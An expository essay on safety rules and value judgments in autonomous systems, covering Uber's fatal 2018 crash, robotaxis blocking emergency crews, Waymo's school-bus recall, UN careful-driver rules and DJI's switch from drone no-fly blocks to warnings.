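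The NTSB found that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and then changed to bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not measure her direction and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, it assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It could have predicted that she would walk across only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Even then, it would have had to infer this from her movement, because it assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near crosswalks.

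The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that came on too abruptly. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits after the delay, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

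By a rough calculation, the car needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 miles per hour at Uber's braking limit, but only about 21 at the braking rate police estimated for that car on that road. It had about 22 metres left. These figures ignore the time brakes take to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her even with full emergency braking, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off during self-driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also found the standard car could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down considerably before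 hitting it.

Uber had relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. The board also noted that people are very bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system, so Uber should have expected an operator's attention to lapse.

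The sensors detected the woman, but the software misclassified her. A better specification could have tolerated that error by keeping her earlier positions. Uber made that change after the crash and also made the software account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Uber's software had no rule for jaywalking, although it was ordinary. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had sometimes met people crossing between intersections and had been trained for it. The road, speed, weather and darkness were all within the domain, which listed conditions for the car but not what people might do there.

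Uber's one-second delay reflected a value judgment that fewer false alarms were worth a higher risk in real emergencies. Uber could defend this only by assuming that the operator was paying attention. It later removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, so the added risk had apparently brought little benefit.

### Robotaxis in the way of fire crews

In San Francisco, stopping itself drew complaints. Koopman and Widen report that the city's emergency services counted at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, which the fire department later raised to 74. Some cars met a situation they couldn't handle and stopped in the way of emergency vehicles. Others drove into emergency scenes, and one dragged downed power lines and yellow barrier tape along the street. Groups of cars also got stranded. One such case was attributed to a concert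 overloading the phone network, even though the concert wasn't on the street where the cars stopped.

Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person. The counts also don't measure how often human drivers get in the way per mile. But a delayed fire engine puts whoever is waiting for it at risk, and firefighters who have to deal with a stranded car have less time for the emergency. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the busiest emergency services in the country.

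Sensing errors explain some of these cases, such as the barrier tape, which software may classify as harmless plastic. They don't explain the cases where a car correctly detects that it can't continue and stops as designed. In safety-filter terms, the stopped car is inside its safe set, because the set covers only what the car might hit and leaves out someone having a heart attack three streets away.

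Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a failure of values. The designers decided whose risk the fallback should reduce, and they gave too little weight to people outside the car's immediate surroundings. They may have overlooked emergency crews at first, which would make it a failure of specification. That excuse became weaker as complaints accumulated and the companies kept testing in the same streets.

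Events in San Francisco also show why the fallback is harder to design for a car than for a factory robot. A stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance, but one that moves out of the way can drag someone, so the right choice depends on what is happening around the car.

Even so, the car may not need a model of what people want. Koopman and Widen suggest that it could follow a fixed rule to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software calculates. It could also avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. The car has to recognise a fire engine to follow the first rule, but people decide in advance how it should treat emergency crews. However, designers tend to learn which rules they need from complaints, and something similar happened later with stopped school buses.

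### How much should "safe" cover?

Koopman and Widen think these incidents show a flaw in how safety is defined. ISO 26262 covers only harm from malfunctions, but a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may be working as intended. ISO 21448, a companion standard, adds hazards from incomplete requirements and technical limits but still focuses on crashes.

They propose counting any adverse outcome as a loss, including damage to society beyond the people directly involved. Risk would cover patterns of losses as well as single events, so a company would have to notice if its incidents clustered in one poor neighbourhood. They would also no longer limit a safety case to "a given environment". A safety case is the structured argument that a system is safe, and without that phrase a company could no longer excuse an accident by saying that the car had left the environment it was designed for.

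Koopman and Widen illustrate the role of legal constraints with a driving system that was recalled because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They ask readers to imagine a study showing that rolling stops reduce rear-end collisions and so improve safety overall. They expect people would still reject the feature, because the car would be breaking the law by design.

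There are good reasons to keep the narrower definition. Engineers can test whether brakes work, or prove that a filter keeps a car away from a wall, only if the list of harms is fixed. Once safety includes every effect on society, no test can establish it, and a company could use a good record on one kind of harm to distract from a bad record on another. Elected officials also have a better claim than carmakers to decide how much delay a city should tolerate. One of Koopman and Widen's own examples shows how far the wider definition could reach. If robotaxis attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, total deaths could rise even though each robotaxi drives as well as a person, and no change to the braking software would prevent this.

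Koopman and Widen accept part of this. They say that ISO 26262 might appropriately keep more restrictive terms, as long as it doesn't stop design teams from using the broader ones. They also say that designers can't be expected to assess every such risk before a launch. In reply to those who would simply interpret the existing terms more generously, they say that companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading makes compliance cheapest.

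The narrow definition seems right for a brake or a collision sensor, and the wider one for deciding whether a fleet may operate in a city. That decision needs information the manufacturer may not have. San Francisco's firefighters knew how a blocked street affects their work, and the companies learned it from them after the cars were on the road.

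## Stopped school buses and the careful-driver standard

A school bus should be easier for a robotaxi to handle than a fire engine, because the law spells out what drivers must do. Every US state requires them to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign, called a stop arm, from the side of the bus. In Texas, other drivers may proceed only when the bus starts moving, the bus driver waves them on, or the signals are turned off.

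The duty to stop for a school bus depends on what the bus is doing and why, not on distance. A car could pass the bus at walking pace, keep every distance that RSS requires, and still break the law. Children getting off a bus may run into the road without looking, so the law requires all traffic to stop instead of relying on each driver to spot them in time.

In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had remained "fully functional while driving past a stopped school bus". No collisions had occurred, and the cars may have stayed within their safety envelope for collisions throughout.

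### From Atlanta to the recall query

The first case to reach NHTSA happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along the other side. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

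| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software version that it later recalls |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the software in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus that is picking up children in Austin |
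| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo had already installed the new software when it filed the recall, so the recall took no cars off the road. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

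The district complained on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing a fix. Waymo was still rolling out the update for most of that time, so some of those cars may have had the old software. But when NHTSA later opened the recall query, it reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November, by which date every affected car had the update. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

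Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and favoured further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The claim about citations fits the known dates, since Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes an incident on 25 March. But the lack of citations may not reflect better driving, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or officer catches it.

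### Why the cars drove on

Waymo blamed the early incidents on a conflict between two rules. It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could therefore calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The rule about keeping out of the way predated the August release, but it began to cause this behaviour only after that release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's fix made remaining stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of its way.

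On this account, the car recognised the bus and had the right rule, but another sensible rule overrode it. The order of the two rules is a value judgment made in advance, like the ranked requirements of the F-16 system. A change to the car's model of humans was enough to make it break the law, although Waymo described no change to either rule.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts this explanation. He says many of the cars in the videos didn't visibly stop or even slow down, so they can't have stopped correctly and then moved off too early. He also points out that a bus with its door open isn't about to move, so cars don't need to get out of its way. Austin's director of school transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, told Ekbatani that some cars treated the bus like a stop sign and others didn't stop at all. Waymo offered its explanation only for "certain circumstances", and the same update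 contained other changes for school buses, so there may well have been several faults.

One later incident was clearly a failure of recognition, and a person made the mistake. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. It would presumably have waited if the worker had answered correctly.

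Another possibility is that stopping for school buses is a norm with too many exceptions to list. Texas drivers, for example, need not stop for a bus on the other roadway of a divided road. A police officer might wave traffic past a bus, an ambulance might be stuck behind the waiting cars, or the bus might have broken down with its lights on. People usually manage in such cases without a list. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo when the car or a remote worker could decide to pass a stopped bus.

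However, none of the incidents that the agencies describe in detail seems to involve an exception. The buses' signals were on, children were getting on or off, and a careful driver would have waited. A car that always waited would sometimes be wrong, but the mistake would usually cause only a short delay. The evidence so far suggests that engineers could write down the rule but had trouble putting it into practice. That conclusion could change, because NHTSA has not yet established what caused most of the later incidents.

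Even so, a rule that is easy to write may be hard to add to a car that already follows many others. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and any pair could conflict in some situation that nobody has tried. Testing the new rule by itself may not reveal such a conflict. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed. Tests in a parking lot can show whether a car recognises a stop arm, but they don't include the traffic that might prompt the car to move.

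The district had proposed the simpler remedy of keeping Waymo's cars off the road on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. A timer could enforce this, as with Cologne's night-time ban on robotic mowers, without the car having to recognise a bus. Koopman also suggested avoiding individual buses, because the district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. He thought Waymo should have taken stopped school buses out of its operational design domain until it could prove that the fix worked.

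Waymo refused to suspend service, against the wishes of the people responsible for the children. With a suspension, it would have lost more than eight hours of service each school day, probably including its busiest hours. In refusing, the company made a judgment about how much risk was tolerable.

### The careful driver in the UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States among the rules' supporters. One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

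Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

The central requirement in the January draft is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive no worse than "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Neither condition contains a number, so manufacturers can't show that they comply by measuring a force or a distance.

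Instead, the rules mostly regulate how a manufacturer establishes that its cars are safe. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on three other things than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning the procedures by which it finds and controls hazards over the life of the product. Auditors check it.
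- The manufacturer writes a safety case, which has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this the draft's "center of gravity".
- The manufacturer monitors its cars on the road and reports how they perform.

Tests on tracks, public roads and in simulation all count as evidence. Sidley notes that regulators may ask for audits or further testing if they doubt the evidence.

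The school bus incidents illustrate why the drafters chose this approach. A pass/fail test can only cover a situation someone has thought of, and few people would have thought of a car that stops for a school bus and then drives on as a courtesy. Waymo's monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September, three days before the first citation, and engineers identified a cause in October. But a year later NHTSA was asking why the incidents had continued.

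This approach is also harder for regulators, who have to find the flaws in a safety case that the company wrote itself. An inspector with a force gauge can check a cobot in an afternoon. Companies also have some say in what the benchmark means. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. The proposal lets them compare the car with a model of a driver or look at how the car behaves. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement by different standards, as they can with the braking assumptions in IEEE 2846.

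The rules leave some value judgments to the people who interpret them. One paragraph of the regulation deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to revise the guidance on it. A duty to avoid disruption can conflict with a duty to stay stopped, and Waymo says this is how its cars went wrong. The drafters also had to consider who counts as a road user. Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting, though the draft already describes animal behavior in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

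UK law has a similar standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The Act was not yet fully in operation in 2026. The government had said it would allow pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026 and aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

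### Safer on average

The second of the UK's aims is close to what engineers call a positive risk balance, which means that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers would. Waymo relies on this kind of comparison. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports this as a 92 percent reduction, along with 80 percent fewer crashes causing any injury and 91 percent fewer causing serious injury. These are the company's own figures, and neither article gives the mileage or the margin of error.

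In 2025, a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano published a fuller study, covering 56.7 million driverless miles through the end of January that year. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). The crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, but Waymo supplied the mileage. Even so, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

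Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, and Waymo passed 100 million miles only in July 2025. Even if its cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have had about a one-in-four chance of getting that far without a death.

Past mileage may also be a poor guide to the current software. Koopman observes that Waymo drove most of its miles with earlier versions, and Waymo traced the school-bus fault it identified to a single release. Since nobody was hit, the illegal passes did not change the crash rate.

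For school buses, the comparison with people looks worse for Waymo. The company believed its November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman divides Austin's 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives 12 per 100 cars, and estimates that only about 1 percent of the city's human drivers were caught. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because robotaxis drive for much of the day. NHTSA's early figures of about 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week imply that each car drives 1,000 miles a week, roughly four times as far as a typical American car. Corrected for mileage, Waymo's rate would still be about three times the human one. A proper comparison would require the number of stopped buses each car encountered, which NHTSA has asked Waymo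 to provide.

A district police official said that about 98 percent of drivers cited through the same cameras in the first semester did not get a second citation, which suggests that people learn from a fine. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one can recur across the fleet until engineers remove it, but a successful fix would also reach every car.

### Average drivers and careful ones

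Beating the average driver is easier than matching a careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. On 12 January, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Passing it was normal on that street that morning, but a careful driver would have stopped.

Koopman wants to apply the careful-driver test to each situation separately. If a careful driver could handle a situation safely, a robotaxi must do so too, however good its record is elsewhere. This doesn't require perfection, since careful drivers also have crashes they can't avoid. But a company couldn't use fewer crashes at intersections to offset illegal passes at bus stops, just as a human driver with a spotless record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

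A crash in Santa Monica shows that the test can be difficult to apply. On 23 January, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time, and a Waymo car hit the child (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported minor injuries. It said that its car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before impact, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour (Education Week, 2026). By these figures, the car hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy that the modelled driver would have, because impact energy is proportional to the square of speed.

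That is a real benefit, but the result depends on when the comparison begins. Waymo put its model driver in "this same situation", which presumably means approaching at the same speed. The comparison therefore measures how well the car reacted, but doesn't much help to judge whether it should have been driving at that speed. A careful driver who had noticed the crossing guard, the children and the double-parked cars might already have slowed down. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools at such times, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

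A better average also leaves open who bears the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen's imagined fleet halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and it still has a positive risk balance. In Austin, passengers benefited from the service while children at bus stops faced an extra risk they had not agreed to. A crash rate can't determine how much of that risk a city should accept, or who should accept it on the children's behalf.

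The average is also the wrong comparison for the Austin district's request. It can show that a city is safer with robotaxis than without them, but the district was asking Waymo to park them during school runs. Waymo could argue that this pause might have caused more injuries than it prevented, because its passengers would have taken cars with human drivers, who crash more often. That would be a good argument if the numbers supported it. Waymo would need to estimate how many passengers would have switched to other cars and how dangerous each illegal pass was, and then say how many prevented passenger injuries would justify one injury to a child.

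## No-fly zones built into drones

The Austin school district wanted to keep robotaxis off the road at certain times, regardless of what the cars could detect. Drone makers have long set similar limits on where their drones can fly. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, began building no-fly zones into its products to keep them out of places such as airports and prisons. In January 2025 it stopped blocking flights into these zones in the United States, and its drones now only warn the pilot.

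### How a drone checks its position

Fortune (2015) describes how a drone gets its position from GPS and compares it with a map of restricted zones. For a circular zone, the software needs only the drone's distance from the centre. For a polygon, a standard method is to draw an imaginary line outward from the drone and count how often it crosses the boundary; an odd number means the drone is inside.

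The software then needs a rule for how to respond. It can show a warning, refuse to take off, or stop the drone in the air at the edge of the zone. Like the cart approaching a wall, the drone needs room to stop. At 19 metres per second, the top speed for the lightest classes in the EU, it needs about 36 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The software has to start braking at least that far from the boundary, with some margin for GPS error.

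At runtime, a geofence is about as free of value judgments as a safety limit can be. It uses only coordinates and, for temporary zones, the time, so it restricts a smuggler and a rescue team alike. Unlike the limits based on walking speed in a factory or braking rates in RSS, it contains no fixed assumptions about people.

### Who draws the zones

A DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Two days later, Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI would release a mandatory update to disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. The Washington radius is almost exactly 25 kilometres, which looks more like a round number than the result of a calculation.

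The zones also covered military bases, nuclear plants and prisons, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. Later in 2015 DJI added temporary zones, such as the airspace above a forest fire. The zones around airports and fires are meant to prevent collisions with aircraft, while those around prisons are meant to keep out smuggled goods. A drone delivering such goods may be flying safely.

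Regulators sometimes create a no-fly zone mainly because of what people on the ground are doing rather than how anyone flies. In December 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) temporarily banned drones over 51 utility sites in New Jersey and New York. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reports that the FAA explained the ban by saying drone sightings seemed to be leading people to point lasers at the sky, which could endanger pilots.

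Governments also differ in how much airspace they restrict, though a drone could enforce a small zone or a large one with the same few lines of code. *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States banned unauthorized drones within one nautical mile of the Mexican border. Beijing, citing security, designated the city's whole administrative area as restricted airspace, according to *Beijing bans drone possession in the city after earlier moves* (Associated Press, 2026).

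### Unlocking a zone

Firefighters and inspectors often have good reasons to fly in restricted places, so a geofence that blocks flights needs a way to let them in. From 2015, users with verified DJI accounts could unlock some zones themselves. For the strictest zones, they had to apply to DJI for a licence and wait for an employee to approve it.

As a result, DJI, a private company, could hold up a flight that the government had already allowed. The FAA's LAANC system can approve flights near airports almost instantly, but DJI concedes in *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool* that a pilot with this approval still had to wait for the company's own review. DJI's airport zones also followed an international template, which did not always match the FAA's map.

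A drone that won't take off can't hit anyone. A hobbyist loses only an afternoon of flying, but a search team can lose time it needs to save a missing person. DJI says such delays were "simply unacceptable" for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. As with the robotaxis that blocked fire crews, the person harmed may be far from the machine.

### What DJI changed in January 2025

DJI replaced its own US map with the FAA's and turned its former no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", according to its announcement, *DJI Updates GEO System in U.S. Consumer & Enterprise Drones*. A pilot who flies near one gets an alert in the app but can continue. When The Verge asked whether this included wildfires, military sites and the White House, DJI confirmed that it applied everywhere in the country, as reported in *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*.

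| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | DJI introduces its geofencing system |
| January 2024 | Warnings replace blocks in the UK, Belgium, France and Germany, among others |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg follow |
| 9 January 2025 | A drone hits a firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles |
| 13 January 2025 | The US change takes effect; the remaining EU countries follow that month |

DJI's main reason was that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. When DJI introduced the system, there were few formal rules for drones. Regulators had since published their own maps and required Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a licence plate, but had not made geofencing compulsory. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook that it does not require geofencing.

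Some people suspected the change was a response to American hostility toward Chinese drone makers. DJI denied this, and it had made the same change in Europe a year earlier, which supports its denial.

DJI's defence is weaker where it says the system had "always been" a tool for education and never for enforcement. In 2015 the company told Fortune that its drones would, by default, not fly into or take off in sensitive locations, which pilots would have seen as enforcement.

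DJI could in principle have avoided much of the delay and still protected against careless flights by keeping the blocks and lifting them automatically for any pilot with FAA approval. This would have needed a reliable link between DJI's system and the FAA's, and some agencies would still have been blocked in an emergency. The principle that operators are responsible for their flights explains the whole change better than the delays do.

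Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the decision a "remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" and worried most about pilots who know little about airspace. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* notes that pilots can switch Remote ID off on drones lighter than 250 grams, so after the change a small drone might enter a restricted zone with nothing to stop it or identify it.

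Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after a flight has gone wrong, but the prospect of punishment deters only people who know they are breaking a rule. A block also stops pilots who don't know the airspace is restricted. Neither does much about someone determined to enter it, because that person can build a drone without either feature.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025 a man launched a drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, he flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires, with two crew aboard, and left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the plane's left wing.

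The crew landed, and repairs cost at least $65,169. Winton and Fry report that the plane was out of service for about five days. Flying's *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty* describes a pause in all aerial firefighting at the Palisades Fire. That pause may have done more harm than the damage to the plane. A judge later sentenced the pilot to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, according to City News Service's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025).

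The collision happened four days before DJI's change, so the change can't have caused it, though news reports often mention the two together. The collision raises more concern about the old system. Engadget identifies the drone as a DJI model under 250 grams, the FAA had already banned drones near the fires, and DJI had advertised temporary zones for forest fires since 2015. The Justice Department's account doesn't explain why the drone got through. DJI may not have added the zone, the pilot may have unlocked it, or the drone's map may have been out of date, in which case the geofence could have worked as designed and still let the drone into the plane's path.

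### Did warnings make flying more dangerous?

DJI says Europe saw "no evidence of increased risk" after the switch, but gives no figures. Schulman says there was "substantial evidence" over the years in favour of automatic geofencing. Neither source is neutral, because DJI was defending its decision and Schulman had run the company's policy during years when it blocked flights.

Reports of trouble have continued. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) says that drones have disrupted airports and caused near-misses with aircraft. It blames a range of people, from hostile states to negligent individuals, and doesn't estimate how many incidents geofencing would have prevented. The number of registered operators in the EU also grew by about 20 percent in a year and passed two million by the end of 2024, so incidents could rise even if pilots were no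 more careless than before. In the United States, an official of the refiners' trade association told Commercial UAV News that its members were seeing more unknown drones over their sites, but that impression can't separate the effect of DJI's change from other causes.

DJI removed the blocks at different times in different countries, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing incursions in Germany and France during 2024 with those in EU countries that kept the blocks until January 2025. They would need the number of flights and the make of each drone, which DJI and the authorities are best placed to supply.

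### What regulators have required since

US law still relies on pilots to stay out of restricted airspace. Congress told the FAA in 2016 to let the owners of sensitive sites apply for drone restrictions, and the agency published its proposal in May 2026, nine years after the original deadline. Under the FAA (2026) proposal, a site would have to count as critical infrastructure, and its owner would have to show that a restriction is necessary. The FAA would weigh that need against the public's right to cross the airspace. The restriction would be a legal one and would not put a geofence around the site or authorize the owner to set one up.

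Whether a drone may enter an ordinary restricted zone would depend partly on who is flying it. Operators who fly under the FAA's commercial rules could cross if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and crossed in the shortest practicable time. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, points out that this exception does not include recreational flyers. A photographer working for an estate agent could therefore cross a zone that a hobbyist with the same drone could not. Comments on the proposal closed on 5 August, and Unmanned Systems Technology estimated that a final rule was at least six to twelve months away.

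In the meantime, people enforce the no-fly zones. Kieldsen (2026) reports in *FBI is seizing drones at the World Cup* that the FBI had seized 13 drones in Atlanta by mid-June during the 2026 tournament, and that pilots faced fines of up to $100,000. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, describes a 26-year-old who faces charges after trying to film a church in Houston. If his drone had been unable to take off in temporary no-fly zones, he might not have made the flight that led to the charges.

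The EU requires more of manufacturers, but it doesn't require drones to block flights into restricted zones either. Under the *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), most drones of 250 grams or more in the standard consumer classes must be able to load official zone data and warn the pilot of a likely breach. They must also warn the pilot when their positioning is too poor for this to work. Manufacturers may add a function that keeps the drone out of a zone, but the drone must clearly tell the pilot when that function intervenes. From January 2026, DJI's drones with EU class labels rely only on maps that national authorities publish, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*.

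The physical limits in the same annex are much stricter. A class C1 drone must weigh less than 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head in a crash, and the pilot can't waive this requirement. By contrast, EU lawmakers let the pilot decide whether to enter a zone. One reason may be that an 80-joule blow is as harmful from a police drone as from anyone else's, whereas permission to enter a zone depends on who is flying and why.

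Blocks may return, as the Commission promises in its plan to assess geofencing that would keep "compliant drones" from entering sensitive areas unintentionally. It also mentions extending the warning requirement to drones above 100 grams, which would cover models like the one in Los Angeles. Drones in the lightest class now have a fixed ceiling of 120 metres above the take-off point, but draft rules that EASA published in September 2026 would loosen this limit. According to Fred (2026), in *Réglementation européenne*, pilots could change that setting but would still have to obey the legal height limit.

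### Maps have authors

DJI's change is close to an experiment on where the value judgment in a geofence lies. The drone compared its coordinates with a map both before and after, but the company changed its view of who should decide whether to fly, and turned a prohibition into advice. DJI replaced the map at the same time, so the comparison is imperfect. But at the edge of a zone that appeared on both maps, the drone would have stopped a pilot the week before the change and only warned them the week after.

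Someone who thinks safety can do without human values might reply that this shows only that people draw the maps, which nobody denied. That is partly right, since the drone made no value judgment under either policy. DJI's reversal could even count in favour of simple constraints, because everyone could see the judgment, argue about it and ask for the old policy back.

Whoever drew the map, someone still has to decide what the drone should do at the edge of a no-fly zone. In a factory, hardly anyone questions whether a light curtain should be allowed to stop a robot, because the employer owns the robot and decides who comes in. A drone pilot, however, may have a legal right to fly that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Somebody must decide that the manufacturer may overrule the pilot before the geofence can enforce a boundary, and improving the maps or sensors doesn't remove the need for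 that decision.

Making these judgments for each site also takes work. The FAA estimates that restrictions at more than 9,000 sites, each with its own application and at least 30 days of public comment, would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or at most about $3,400 per site. That is a small expense for a refinery, which stays in the same place from year to year. A wildfire moves within hours, so a zone around it is useful only if someone redraws the map and the drone receives the new version before take-off.

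## Robots that take open instructions from language models

A drone enforces a no-fly zone by comparing its position with a list of places that people drew up beforehand. Some robots are now meant to work without such a list. The user tells the robot in ordinary words what to do, and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works out how to do it from the words and the camera images. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a recent example from Google DeepMind.

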